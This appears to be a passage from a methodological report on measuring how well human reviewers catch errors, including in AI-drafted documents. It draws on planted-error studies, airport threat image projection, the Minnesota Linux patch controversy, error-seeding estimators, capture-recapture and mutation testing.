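√(9 × 0.287 × 0.713) ≈ 1.36.

The variance was therefore about twice as large as expected, which implies a correlation of about 0.12 between one reviewer's results on different errors. The true correlation is probably higher, because this calculation treats all nine errors as equally hard to catch. Some reviewers were evidently more thorough than others, or at least wrote more down.

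*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials of reviewer training, one of them at the *BMJ*, and found that training had no effect on the quality of reviews. The results varied a lot between trials, and the pooled measure was the overall quality of a review, not the share of flaws the reviewer caught.

In 2026 a team led by Ruslan Rust at the University of Southern California gave the altered papers to 15 language models and reported the results in a preprint, *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*. According to the Polish news site Geekweek, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96 per cent of the planted errors, compared with 27 per cent for the human reviewers. The weakest model found more than half. Geekweek doesn't explain why 27 per cent is slightly lower than the averages for major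 errors in the original trial.

The models could have seen the original papers during training and remembered them, so the team also tested them on 58 clinical trials published in 2026, most of which appeared after the models' training ended. The models had no internet access, and their detection rate reached 99 per cent. Memory is therefore unlikely to explain the high scores. The 607 reviewers never saw these newer papers, however, so their 27 per cent detection rate isn't directly comparable with the models' 99 per cent.

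A more serious objection is that nobody had asked the reviewers to list every error. A reviewer who notices that the randomisation was faulty can recommend rejection and stop there. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the comparison somewhat unfair because a language model won't stop early. The models also had the benefit of current guidance on clinical trials, some of which was not in common use in 2008.

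The 27 per cent is best understood as the share of errors that reviewers reported when asked to judge a paper. They may have noticed more. But they reported more than one major error on average, so they didn't all stop at the first. Even if they noticed twice as many errors as they reported, the share would be 54 per cent, still far below 96. Unreported errors probably explain some of the gap but not all. To find out how much, researchers could recruit new reviewers and ask a random half to list every error, while giving the rest a journal's usual instructions.

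The models also reported problems in 14 to 29 per cent of cases where nobody had altered the paper. Geekweek describes these as false alarms, but some may have been natural errors. The problem they reported most often in unaltered papers was that the results didn't adequately support the conclusions, which is sometimes true of published research.

### Errors that every AI system missed

AI systems did worse on the 100 errors that Litvak planted in ten psychology papers. The best, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30. Litvak ran these tests between March and June 2026 and had deliberately made the errors hard to catch, often by deleting text. The lower scores could reflect older models, harder errors or both.

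In one of the seven omissions that every system missed, Litvak deleted the statements about preregistration (publicly recording a study's plan in advance) and the assurance that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried several analyses and reported the one that worked. Litvak argues that a careful reviewer would ask about this. That may be true, but many published studies were never preregistered, so it isn't clear that a reviewer who doesn't ask has made a mistake. No people reviewed the altered papers, so we don't know whether a human reviewer would have caught any of the seven.

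Litvak emphasises how differently the eleven systems performed, since pooling their results raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93 out of 100. But the systems also tended to miss the same errors. If they had missed errors independently, the chance of all eleven missing a given error would have been about 0.00015, and together they would almost certainly have caught all 100. The seven errors that all of them missed suggest that adding more AI systems of the same kind won't find everything.

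The choice of system also matters a great deal. In Zubeldia and colleagues' tests on scientific papers, the two best systems caught between 61 and 81 per cent of the planted errors, depending on the system and the field. Two freely available models that their developers had tuned to review machine-learning papers caught less than 3 per cent, even in that field.

### Measuring unaided people

AI tools that are good at finding flaws make it harder to measure how well people review without AI, because participants have more to gain from breaking a ban on it. In Litvak's tests, GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents to check a paper, so the price won't deter them.

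Unaided review may also become less common at work. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, mention that the AAAI-26 conference added an AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. They claim that AI reviews are now better than those of well-paid experts by every measure they could construct, but they also cite a comparison of 119 articles in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. Both results concern the overall quality of reviews, and a person could write a worse review than an AI system but still catch an important error that it missed.

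When a checker has examined a draft, a person's catch rate for the errors it missed is more useful than their overall catch rate. Suppose a set of drafts contains 100 seeded errors, of which the checker catches 71 and people working alone catch 50. If people catch half of the 29 errors the checker missed, the two together could catch about 85. If people catch only a fifth of them, the total is about 77. People's unaided catch rate is 50 per cent in both cases, so it can't show how much they add to the checker.

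An experimenter can find this out by running the checker on the altered drafts, without showing participants the results, and then calculating separate human catch rates for the errors it caught and the errors it missed. Comparing the two rates may also expose cheating. If a supposedly unaided participant catches nearly all of the 71 errors the checker caught and almost none of the 29 it missed, the participant may have used AI. This pattern wouldn't prove cheating, because people and AI systems may find some of the same errors hard.

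People who work with a checker also have to decide which of its comments to believe. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers to catch 71 planted errors, or about 51 comments for every seven errors. Many of the other comments may have been valid, but someone has to check them. An experiment on this kind of review should include false comments as well as seeded errors, and count how many false comments people accept.

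The rate at which reviewers catch errors without AI help is still needed as a baseline, and it may stay useful for longer than any result about a particular AI system. Human review takes most of the time and money in these experiments, while running a new checker on old drafts costs little. Rust's team could compare 2026 models with reviewers from 2008 because the altered papers and the human results still existed. To allow such comparisons, experimenters should keep their altered drafts and answer keys but not post them online, where they could end up in the next model's training data.

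## Planting errors in live work

Nobody relied on the altered drafts in the experiments described so far, but an organisation can also plant errors in drafts that its staff review as part of their job. For example, a hospital's software might alter one in fifty discharge summaries before a doctor opens them. When the doctor finishes reviewing an altered summary, the software displays the planted error and restores the original text before the summary is sent.

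Live seeding makes it practical to use a realistic base rate. If 2 per cent of drafts contain errors, estimating the catch rate takes 4,800 reviews, which a hospital that signs 200 summaries a day completes in 24 days. The doctors also have real patients and their usual tools and interruptions. But if the software fails, a planted error can reach a patient.

### Threat image projection

The longest-running example is probably threat image projection (TIP), an airport system that adds fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags. QinetiQ, which produced *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, has supported the UK's regulated programme for more than 20 years.

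Airports typically project fictional items onto 1 to 4 per cent of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns immediately whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener has to inspect the same bag again without it. If it wasn't, staff search the bag or test it for traces of explosive. When a screener misses a fictional item, a message appears after a set time.

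The system records each fictional item as a hit or a miss. Rapiscan, a maker of screening equipment, also lets supervisors compare how many bags screeners have seen and change how often the fictional items appear. In the European Union, screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold must have extra training. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their results.

TIP is safer than planting errors in AI drafts because the software changes the X-ray image and not the bag, so a fault can't put a weapon on a plane. Someone will use the AI draft itself, so a planted error left in it can do harm.

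### What a screener's hit rate shows

Buser and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million TIP results from 728 screeners at one airport over four years. They measured the scores' *reliability*, the share of the variation between screeners that reflects real differences and not luck. In the first six months, a screener needed to see 93 fictional items for a reliability of 0.7, the minimum they recommend for comparing groups. In the last six months, a screener needed to see 189, because the average hit rate had risen and screeners differed less.

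Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, if a score has consequences for an individual. Reaching 0.9 would have taken 357 to 728 items, depending on the period, but the average screener saw 345 in six months.

A doctor who checks ten drafts a day, with errors seeded in 2 per cent of them, receives one seeded error a week and needs 500 working days to receive 100. Twenty such doctors would receive 100 in 25 working days. Live seeding is therefore a reasonable way to monitor a department but a poor way to appraise one doctor.

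The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79 per cent of these items. A screener whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a 79 per cent chance to about 85 per cent. TIP scores are therefore some guide to who is better at finding weapons. But hit rates were higher on TIP than in the covert tests, so a screener who finds 90 per cent of the fictional items should not be expected to find 90 per cent of real ones.

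The scores also leave out false alarms. The system gave Buser and colleagues only total counts of rejected bags, and screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons such as oversized bottles of liquid. A rising hit rate could therefore partly reflect screeners rejecting bags more often.

Some of the fictional items are also too obvious. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 TIP images and, after correcting for how they had chosen the images, estimated that 34 per cent looked wrong. An item might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse where no attacker would hide it. The problem affected 65 per cent of images when the item was projected onto loose belongings in a tray, but only 8 per cent when it was projected onto a bag. The researchers warn that screeners might start looking for these artefacts instead of for weapons. Doctors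 could do the same if, say, every planted error were a changed date.

### Known-answer items in data labelling

Companies and researchers who pay people online to label data similarly mix in items whose correct labels they already know, often called gold questions, to judge each worker. In *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (2021), workers judged references from Wikidata, a free database, in groups of six. Two in each group had known answers, and the researchers marked a worker's contributions for rejection if the worker's answers didn't match them.

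These items are safer than seeded errors because they don't have to contain anything false. If a worker gets one wrong, the only result is a bad label, which the researchers can throw away.

The main weakness of planted items is that workers learn to recognise them. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that a small pool of gold questions causes problems when the questions repeat and workers flag them. The Wikidata researchers set aside 45 known items for each set of 385 references. If one worker had labelled a whole set, each known item would have come up about four times and every other reference once. A worker who noticed this could answer the repeated items carefully, rush through the rest and still get an excellent score.

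Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether airport screeners' hit rates rose because the screeners got better or because they had grown familiar with the images. The airport's two libraries each held about 1,000 images, and the airport replaced at least 10 per cent of them each year. A hospital could avoid this problem by never showing a doctor the same seeded error twice, but it would need a steady supply of new ones.

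Researchers interviewed for *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021) also doubted that gold questions suit open-ended tasks such as writing, where someone has to check the work by hand. Reviewing a draft is partly open-ended. Software can detect whether a planted date is still there, but it may not be able to determine whether a rewritten paragraph is right.

### The University of Minnesota case

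In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed patches, or proposed code changes, to the volunteers and employees who maintain the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. This is the best-known example of planting errors in live work without consent, although it didn't test how well people review AI drafts, because people had written the patches.

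Researchers at the University of Minnesota wanted to show that someone could slip harmful changes past Linux's reviewers. In *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), they explained that they hadn't asked permission because the maintainers would then have watched for the patches.

IEEE S&P (2021), the security conference that had accepted the paper, later reported that the researchers had sent five patches from two anonymous email addresses. One was valid, one was unrelated and sent by accident, and three were flawed. The maintainers accepted none of the flawed patches, though not necessarily because they had noticed the flaws. A rejection therefore didn't show that a maintainer had caught the flaw, and the conference concluded that the experiments didn't provide convincing evidence for the paper's main claims.

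People began to object in November 2020, after the researchers posted the paper's abstract on Twitter. The conference asked the researchers to consult their university's ethics board, which decided that the work wasn't research on human subjects, and the conference kept the paper. It later investigated and found that the researchers hadn't given the board enough detail. It also criticised the deception, the lack of debriefing and the risk of adding bugs to critical software, and argued that a controlled experiment on a simulated project would have been at least as informative and much less likely to do harm.

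The dispute grew in April 2021, when the same group sent more patches for an unrelated project. These were genuine, but a senior maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, banned the whole university from contributing. Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper on 26 April, saying they should have involved community leaders beforehand and didn't want the study to be a model for others.

By then, three flawed patches that never got into the kernel had left the maintainers unsure which of the university's earlier work they could trust. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*, they re-examined 435 contributions and found 349 correct and 39 in need of fixing.

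The wasted time also caused resentment. Tarreau (2021), in *Re: An open letter to the Linux community*, asked one critic of the kernel's corporate backers to consider the people who spend their free evenings reviewing patches. The Linux kernel documentation's *Researcher Guidelines* now require researchers to get explicit agreement from any developers they study. The guidelines say that developers have consented to receive good-faith contributions, but not intentionally flawed ones.

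### Safeguards for AI drafts

The table shows how a hospital could seed errors in discharge summaries more safely.

| Safeguard | How it would work | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Record of every seed | Before anyone opens the draft, the software stores the original wording, the altered wording and their location | The hospital can't find the error later, or counts it as the AI's own mistake |
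| Automatic removal | The software restores the original and won't release the letter until it has done so | A doctor misses the error and the family doctor acts on it |
| No high-harm errors | The software never alters doses, allergies or urgent advice | Someone acts on a dangerous error before the software removes it |
| General consent | Doctors agree that some drafts will contain planted errors, without being told which | Doctors feel deceived and stop trusting the hospital |
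| Debriefing | The doctor sees the error and the correct text immediately afterwards | The doctor remembers a false fact about the patient, or blames the AI for it |

Automatic removal is difficult because people may make other edits based on the planted error. Suppose the software changes the date of a clinic appointment from 12 May to 19 May. The doctor doesn't notice, and adds a request for a blood test the day before, on 18 May. If the software then restores the appointment to 12 May, the blood test will take place six days after the appointment. The doctor therefore needs to reread the corrected letter before it goes out, just as a screener has to look at the bag again. Other staff who open the draft in the meantime should see only the original.

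If the hospital excluded high-harm errors, such as the altered furosemide dose, it would learn little about how often doctors catch dangerous mistakes. Doctors might also work out that the doses are never altered and check them less. The hospital would have to use fictitious patients to test whether doctors catch such errors.

People can give general consent to a test without knowing which items are planted, which addresses the Minnesota researchers' worry that asking permission would ruin the test. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew that TIP was monitoring them, but not which bags would contain a fictional item, and they still missed some. The Minnesota researchers could have asked Linux maintainers to agree to receive a few flawed patches over the following year, with someone senior ready to stop any that got through.

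Consent from employees is weaker than consent from volunteers, because a doctor may not feel able to refuse. In the comments under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one reader compared the Linux study to the fake phishing emails that employers send to test their staff. Another replied that someone senior authorises those tests and that staff have usually accepted monitoring as a condition of their job. Those conditions make the tests legitimate, though staff may still dislike them. Doctors would have less reason to object if the hospital used the results only to assess departments, and only department-level results are likely to be reliable anyway.

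### Do planted errors keep reviewers alert?

The US Transportation Security Administration says on an archived page, *Threat Image Projection*, that the images keep its officers "focused and attentive". QinetiQ also advertises better vigilance. Neither gives evidence on the page where it makes the claim.

The evidence from airports is mixed at best. A newsletter from the research centre CASRA (2018) describes a study of TIP data in which busy screeners' performance fell after ten minutes. Planted items evidently didn't prevent the decline, though it might have been worse without them. Planted items helped in the laboratory, but they appeared in half of the extra displays, compared with a few per cent of bags at an airport.

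A more basic question is whether extra alertness is worth the time it takes. Lijo's model of a rational reviewer, in which missing an error is as bad as losing 600 minutes of work, gives a rough answer. Suppose 4 per cent of drafts contain natural errors, the hospital plants errors in another 2 per cent, and the reviewer treats missing either kind as equally bad.

| What the reviewer believes about natural errors | Checking time per draft | Natural errors caught |
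|---|---|---|
| 4 per cent, without seeding | 7.8 minutes | 79 per cent |
| 4 per cent, with seeding | 9.8 minutes | 86 per cent |
| 0.4 per cent, without seeding | None | None |
| 0.4 per cent, with seeding | 5.2 minutes | 65 per cent |

In a model of 100 drafts, seeding wastes time if the reviewer already knows the true error rate, because it adds about 200 minutes of checking and prevents about 170 minutes' worth of losses. If the reviewer thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are, seeding adds 520 minutes of checking and prevents about 1,500 minutes' worth of losses. The model hasn't been tested on people, but it makes sense that the alertness seeding produces is worth the extra checking only if reviewers were checking too little to begin with.

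The model also favours seeding by assuming that time spent looking for planted errors is equally effective for finding natural ones, which won't be true if the planted errors are easy to recognise. Buser and colleagues point out that screeners may also wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system has told them it contains no fictional item. Satisfaction of search could also lead a doctor who has found the planted error to miss a natural one.

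Each doctor would spend very little time handling one seeded error a week. Resentment is probably a bigger problem, especially if doctors have no say in the programme or fear that a missed error will count against them. A hospital with good evidence of careful review has little reason to take that risk, but the case for trying it is much stronger where doctors sign most drafts within seconds.

### Proposals for AI review

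In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose planting known errors, or "canaries", in the output of AI agents to test the people overseeing them. They argue that overseeing agents weakens the skills it requires, partly because people approve so many requests that they stop paying attention. Canaries could reveal when this has happened. But they also say that agents produce more material than anyone can properly review. If so, a missed canary may just show that the overseer had too much to read, and planting more won't help.

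*Human review*, part of the guidance on auditing AI from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, lists a related idea, "mystery shopping", as an option for making sure that human review is meaningful. Deliberately misleading information is provided when a reviewer disagrees with the AI. The guidance doesn't explain how this would work, but it may mean testing whether reviewers stick to a correct judgement under pressure rather than whether they notice an error.

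Both are suggestions, and no trial of live seeding in AI review appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. A hospital could run one by introducing seeding in randomly chosen departments, then auditing finished letters from every department for natural errors. If the departments with seeding didn't have fewer natural errors, the hospital would have little reason to continue seeding except to measure catch rates.

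## Whether catching seeded errors predicts catching natural ones

A hospital that plants errors in AI-drafted discharge summaries can measure how many of them its doctors catch, but it is more concerned with the errors the software makes on its own. Harlan Mills proposed adding known faults to programs to estimate how many of the original faults remained. The method works only if planted and natural errors are equally easy to catch.

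### Mills's estimator

Suppose a set of drafts contains *S* seeded errors and an unknown number, *N*, of natural ones. Reviewers catch *s* of the seeded errors and *n* of the natural ones. Mills's method assumes that they catch the same share of both:

*n* ÷ *N* = *s* ÷ *S*, so *N* = *nS* ÷ *s*

If the reviewers catch 15 of 20 seeded errors, their catch rate is 75 per cent. If they also catch 12 natural errors, at the same rate, the drafts contained 12 × 20 ÷ 15 = 16 natural errors, and four remain. In an exercise set by Cameron, testers find 73 of 100 seeded faults and 219 real ones. They would estimate that the program had 300 real faults, 81 of them still undiscovered.

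With only 20 seeds, luck can strongly affect the measured catch rate. *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) shows how to calculate confidence limits for Mills's method. Reviewers who catch 15 of 20 seeds could have a true catch rate of roughly 51 to 91 per cent, which puts the number of natural errors between about 13 and 24. If they caught 150 of 200, the range for natural errors would narrow to about 15 to 18.

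If natural errors are harder to catch than seeded ones, adding seeds doesn't correct the estimate, because it only makes the measured catch rate for seeds more precise. If reviewers catch natural errors at *k* times the rate for seeded ones, the estimated number of natural errors becomes *N* = *nS* ÷ (*ks*). The table shows this estimate at different values of *k* for the same review, which caught 15 of 20 seeds and 12 natural errors.

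| Ease of catching natural errors, relative to seeds (*k*) | Natural errors at the start | Natural errors remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Equally easy (1) | 16 | 4 |
| Three quarters as easy (0.75) | 21 | 9 |
| Half as easy (0.5) | 32 | 20 |
| A quarter as easy (0.25) | 64 | 52 |

Which row is right can't be determined from the review itself. The ratio may also fall as a review goes on, since people tend to fix the obvious natural errors first. New seeds planted late in a review will probably be easier to catch than the natural errors that remain. If reviewers catch no natural errors, the estimate is zero, whether the drafts had none or the reviewers missed them all.

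*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tests the assumptions behind the method. The researchers took 17 Pascal programs that different programmers had written to do the same job, and made 408 versions with one seeded error each. They measured an error's difficulty by how long the program ran, on average, before failing. Both seeded and natural errors could be extremely hard to find, which the researchers took as support for the assumption that the two kinds are about equally difficult. This support is fairly weak, because two groups of errors can cover the same range of difficulty and still differ on average. Errors of the same type also varied in difficulty, so matching seeded errors to natural ones by type alone doesn't ensure that they are equally hard to find.

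Sometimes a seeded error corrected a natural one, which violates an assumption of the method. The same could happen in a discharge summary if the patient lives alone but the model wrote that he lives with his daughter. A program that alters social details could change this to "lives alone", and the planted "error" would be true.

### Rates and rankings

Mills's estimator works only if reviewers catch the same share of seeded errors as natural ones. Many experimenters only want to compare reviewers or tools, which requires different evidence.

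| Claim | What it would justify | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| People catch the same share of seeded and natural errors | Estimating how many errors get through | Both catch rates for the same people, with a nearly complete list of natural errors |
| People who catch more seeded errors also catch more natural ones | Choosing reviewers, or deciding who needs training | Both scores for each of many reviewers |
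| Tools that help people catch more seeded errors also help them catch more natural ones | Choosing a tool or interface | Both catch rates with each tool, with people assigned to tools at random |

Seeded errors can rank reviewers correctly even when they give the wrong catch rates for natural errors. Suppose three doctors catch 80, 60 and 40 per cent of seeded errors but only 40, 30 and 20 per cent of natural ones. Mills's estimator would put the number of natural errors at half the true figure, but the ranking of the doctors would still be correct. The ranking holds whenever natural errors are harder for everyone to a similar degree. An incomplete list of natural errors also distorts rankings less than rates, because every doctor is scored against the same list.

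Airport screeners' hit rates on fictional weapons were too high, but they still partly predicted which screeners would do better in covert tests. Because the items in both tests were planted, this shows only that rankings can carry over from one artificial test to another.

Reviewers or tools ranked by how many seeded errors are caught may rank differently on natural ones. A reviewer with a good ear for awkward sentences may catch many clumsy seeds but few natural errors. With tools, the mix of errors alone can reverse the ranking. Suppose that people using tool A catch 80 per cent of wrong numbers and 20 per cent of omissions, while people using tool B catch 60 and 50 per cent. If 80 per cent of the seeds are wrong numbers and the rest are omissions, people catch 68 per cent of the seeds with tool A and 58 per cent with tool B. If 70 per cent of the natural errors are omissions and the rest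 are wrong numbers, they catch 38 per cent with tool A and 53 per cent with tool B. An experimenter who reported only the overall catch rates for seeds would recommend the wrong tool. Reporting a separate rate for each type of error would prevent this, as long as people found seeded and natural errors of each type equally hard to catch.

### Natural errors that someone has already caught

These claims are hard to test by measuring how many natural errors people catch, because experimenters usually know about a natural error only because someone already caught it. Their collection will therefore contain too many easy ones. The "human detected" ChatGPT bugs that OpenAI used to test CriticGPT have this problem.

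Testing people only on natural errors that an earlier reviewer found can greatly overstate how many natural errors people catch. Suppose a set of drafts contains 50 easy natural errors and 50 hard ones, and each reviewer has an 80 per cent chance of catching each easy error and a 20 per cent chance of catching each hard one. Reviewers will catch half the errors on average. If an experimenter uses only the errors that one reviewer finds, the test will contain about 40 easy errors and 10 hard ones. A second reviewer will catch about 32 of the easy errors and 2 of the hard ones, or 34 out of 50. The experimenter will conclude that people catch 68 per cent of natural errors, when the true figure is 50 per cent.

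If people also caught 68 per cent of the seeded errors, the two rates would match. The seeds would seem to be a good substitute for natural errors, but they would still be too easy to catch.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction. A hospital might collect its natural errors from complaints by family doctors. The doctor who signed the letter has already missed these errors, so they will probably be harder to catch than average.

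### Two independent reviewers

Biologists who want to know how many fish are in a lake can catch some, mark them, put them back and see how many of the next catch have marks. This method, called capture-recapture, also works for errors. Two people review the same drafts without consulting each other, and the errors that one person finds take the place of Mills's seeds. If one finds *a* errors, the other finds *b*, and *m* errors are on both lists, the estimated total is

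*N* = *ab* ÷ *m*.

For example, if one doctor finds 10 errors, another finds 12, and they have 8 in common, the estimated total is 15. The doctors have found 14 different errors between them, so probably only one is left. This method uses only natural errors, so it avoids the question of whether seeded errors are realistic.

The formula assumes that the errors one reviewer misses are no harder than average for the other to find, which is rarely true. With the 100 errors described above, each reviewer finds about 50, and about 34 of those are the same. The formula gives 50 × 50 ÷ 34 ≈ 74 errors in total. The reviewers have found 66, so the estimated number left is about 8, but the actual number is 34. The next table shows what would happen if a third reviewer with the same abilities read the same drafts.

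| Who found the error | Number of errors | Share a third reviewer would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers | 34 | 76 per cent |
| Only one reviewer | 32 | 50 per cent |
| Neither reviewer | 34 | 24 per cent |

Combining the two reviewers' lists would barely reduce the selection problem. The third reviewer would catch 64 per cent of the 66 errors on the combined list and 68 per cent of those on a single list. But if people catch errors that both reviewers found much more often than errors that only one found, as in the first two rows, they will probably do worse still on errors that neither found.

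Shared blind spots can be even more serious. If neither reviewer opens the chart, neither will find any dose that is wrong but plausible, and those errors won't affect the estimate. Dividing up the work causes the opposite problem and makes the estimate too high. If one doctor concentrates on medicines and the other on appointments, they might find 10 errors each with only one in common, and the formula will give a total of 100.

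Software engineers have used capture-recapture to estimate how many defects remain after people inspect a program. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* reports that the estimates are sometimes extremely high or low, and that users can't tell when to trust them. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* tested the methods on data from real inspections and reports that earlier studies of software had not compared the estimates with the actual number of defects remaining.

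An audit of medical dictation shows how the method might work on clinical text. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) had two annotators independently mark errors in 33 notes. Together they marked 329 errors, 171 of which both found. If each found about 250, the estimated total is 250 × 250 ÷ 171 ≈ 365, so both missed about 36. The estimate is only approximate because Zhou and colleagues don't give each annotator's total. They also report that the annotators missed an average of 22 per cent of each other's errors, but these counts imply about 32 per cent.

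Most of the errors that only one annotator found were minor changes to ordinary English words, but 32 of the 158 involved clinical information. Both annotators compared the notes with the same reference transcript. If whoever wrote the transcript had misheard a drug's name in the same way as the software, neither annotator would have noticed, and the estimate wouldn't have included that error.

### Artificial and real software faults

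Software engineers have compared artificial and real faults more thoroughly than document-review researchers have. They usually make the artificial faults with simple rules, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign or deleting a line. Each altered program is called a mutant. A test suite, a collection of automatic checks, detects a mutant if at least one check fails. A test suite's mutation score is the share of mutants it detects.

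In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) compared mutants with real faults and with faults that engineers had planted by hand. The real faults came from Space, a European Space Agency program with 38 known faults. The hand-planted ones came from seven smaller programs often used in testing experiments. Andrews and colleagues assembled 5,000 random test suites of 100 tests each for every program.

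On the program Space, the test suites detected an average of 75 per cent of the mutants and 77 per cent of the real faults. On the other seven programs, they detected 90 to 99 per cent of the mutants but only 63 to 93 per cent of the hand-planted faults. Andrews and colleagues concluded that mutants can represent real faults well, and that hand-planted faults can make testing look less effective than it is.

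The hand-planted faults may have been too hard because of how they were selected, rather than because people naturally invent hard faults. The engineers had tried to make their faults realistic, but the researchers who assembled the set then discarded about 38 per cent of the candidates for being too easy to detect and 18 per cent for being too hard. Filtering seeded errors in AI drafts by difficulty could distort catch rates in the same way. Also, only one program, Space, had real faults, and the hand-planted faults were in other programs, so the close match on Space could be partly a coincidence.

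*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) used a much larger sample of 357 real faults from five Java programs. When developers fix a fault, they often add a test that would have exposed it. For 73 per cent of the faults, these new tests also detected mutants that the old tests had missed.

For the other 95 faults, the new tests detected no additional mutants. Just and colleagues thought that better rules for making mutants could cover 32 of these. For example, one program looked for the first full stop in a name when it should have looked for the last, and the usual rules don't make that kind of substitution. They could think of no suitable rule for the remaining 63. AI drafts probably contain errors like these too, such as a misunderstanding that runs through a whole letter.

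Just and colleagues also found that test suites with higher mutation scores were more likely to detect real faults, even after controlling for how much of the program the tests ran. Detection of real faults correlated more strongly with mutation score than with the share of statements the tests ran. But developers had already found and fixed all 357 faults, so this sample has the selection problem too.

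Later research is less encouraging about using mutation scores to predict how many real faults a test suite will find. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) cites a large study that found a weak correlation once the researchers controlled for the number of tests. Larger suites usually detect more mutants and more real faults, so both counts can rise together even if mutants are poor substitutes for real faults. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) is more favourable, having analysed almost 15 million mutants and past fixes of serious faults. It concluded that mutants would have alerted developers to gaps in their tests that let those faults through. The findings are compatible because a mutant can reveal a missing test even if the overall score is a poor guide to how many real faults the suite will find.

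*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) examined tests written by language models. Among suites of the same size from the same model, a higher mutation score was only weakly related to finding more real bugs. But when the researchers averaged each model's results, models with higher mutation scores tended to find more real bugs, with a correlation of about 0.70. Mutants may therefore be good enough for choosing a model, even if they are not much use for choosing between two of its test suites. However, with a normalised version of the score, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.39 and was no longer statistically significant.

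All of this research concerns test suites, which differ from people. Awkward wording can reveal a planted error to a person but not to a test, which compares a program's output with the expected answer. People can also get tired, or come to expect fewer errors after many good drafts. The software research is most useful for showing what to control for. Reviewers who spend longer on each draft, or flag more passages, will probably catch more of both seeded and natural errors, just as larger test suites do.

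### Natural errors in human-edited drafts

A few studies have recorded what people did with particular natural errors. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit in which five of the six physicians deleted a made-up mention of a splint and dressing. That is a repair rate of 83 per cent, but with six people and one error, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 36 to almost 100 per cent.

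The physicians had also written their own notes on the same 50 cases and started editing the AI drafts an hour later, so they may well have remembered which patients had a splint. A doctor who relies on AI drafts at work would not have the advantage of having written each note first.

The same audit found six omissions, but the researchers didn't check whether the physicians restored the missing items when editing the drafts. Instead, they looked at the notes the physicians had written without AI and found that 21 of 36 left out the same item. They took this as a sign that the items were not very important. That may be right, but a physician who forgets something when writing a note is also likely not to notice that it's missing from a draft.

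Removing one false statement also doesn't prove that the editing improved the notes overall. Independent physicians, who didn't know which notes had been edited, rated the unedited drafts slightly higher for correctness (4.45 out of 5) than the edited ones (4.38). The raters often disagreed about correctness, so this difference is weak evidence.

People did far worse with some errors that Do, Mirani and colleagues noticed in AI drafts of audio descriptions, the narration that tells blind people what is happening in a video (*How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, 2026). Thirty people with no experience of the work described five short videos, starting from an AI draft for four of them. Some drafts came from a simple prompt, and others from a better system that followed professional guidelines.

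| Natural error | Draft | Editors who changed or restored it |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the viewer to turn a sheet of paper 45 degrees, when the video shows 90 | Better system | 1 of 13 |
| Puts a circle in the wrong place on a diagram of a neuron | Better system | 2 of 15 |
| Leaves out an on-screen instruction to add baking powder | Better system | 5 of 8 |
| Leaves out the same instruction | Simple prompt | 1 of 6 |

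One of the two people who changed the description of the circle only deleted the word "center", which may not count as a repair.

These editors dealt with the missing baking powder more often than the wrong angle, at least when the rest of the draft was good. An omission can evidently be easy to catch when the source shows the missing information prominently. Of the 16 people who described the video without a draft, 14 included the instruction, so starting from a draft may have made people less likely to notice it.

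Do and colleagues found the wrong angle by inspecting the drafts, so their list didn't depend on an editor having caught it. But they presented the angle and the circle as examples of subtle errors that most editors had left in. This creates a different selection problem, because examples chosen for that reason are likely to be harder to catch than the average natural error.

The older audit by Zhou and colleagues comes closer to a complete count. They compared 217 notes, dictated in 2016, with careful transcripts of the original recordings. This let them count the errors left after a professional transcriptionist edited the software's version, and again after the doctor signed it.

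| Version | All errors | Clinically significant errors | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's transcript | 8,161 | 468 | 63.6 per cent |
| After the transcriptionist | 461 | 41 | 14.7 per cent |
| After the doctor signed | 328 | 21 | 7.8 per cent |

The fall from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent that *For the record* cites is in the share of notes with at least one clinically significant error. The number of such errors fell by more than 95 per cent.

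Transcriptionists reduced errors by 94 per cent, and doctors reduced what was left by 29 per cent. These figures aren't a fair comparison of reviewing skill, because the doctors saw only the errors that the transcriptionists had missed, and half of them took more than about 23 hours to sign the note after it came back. Both percentages are net reductions, so if the transcriptionists or doctors introduced new errors, they removed slightly more of the original ones than the table shows.
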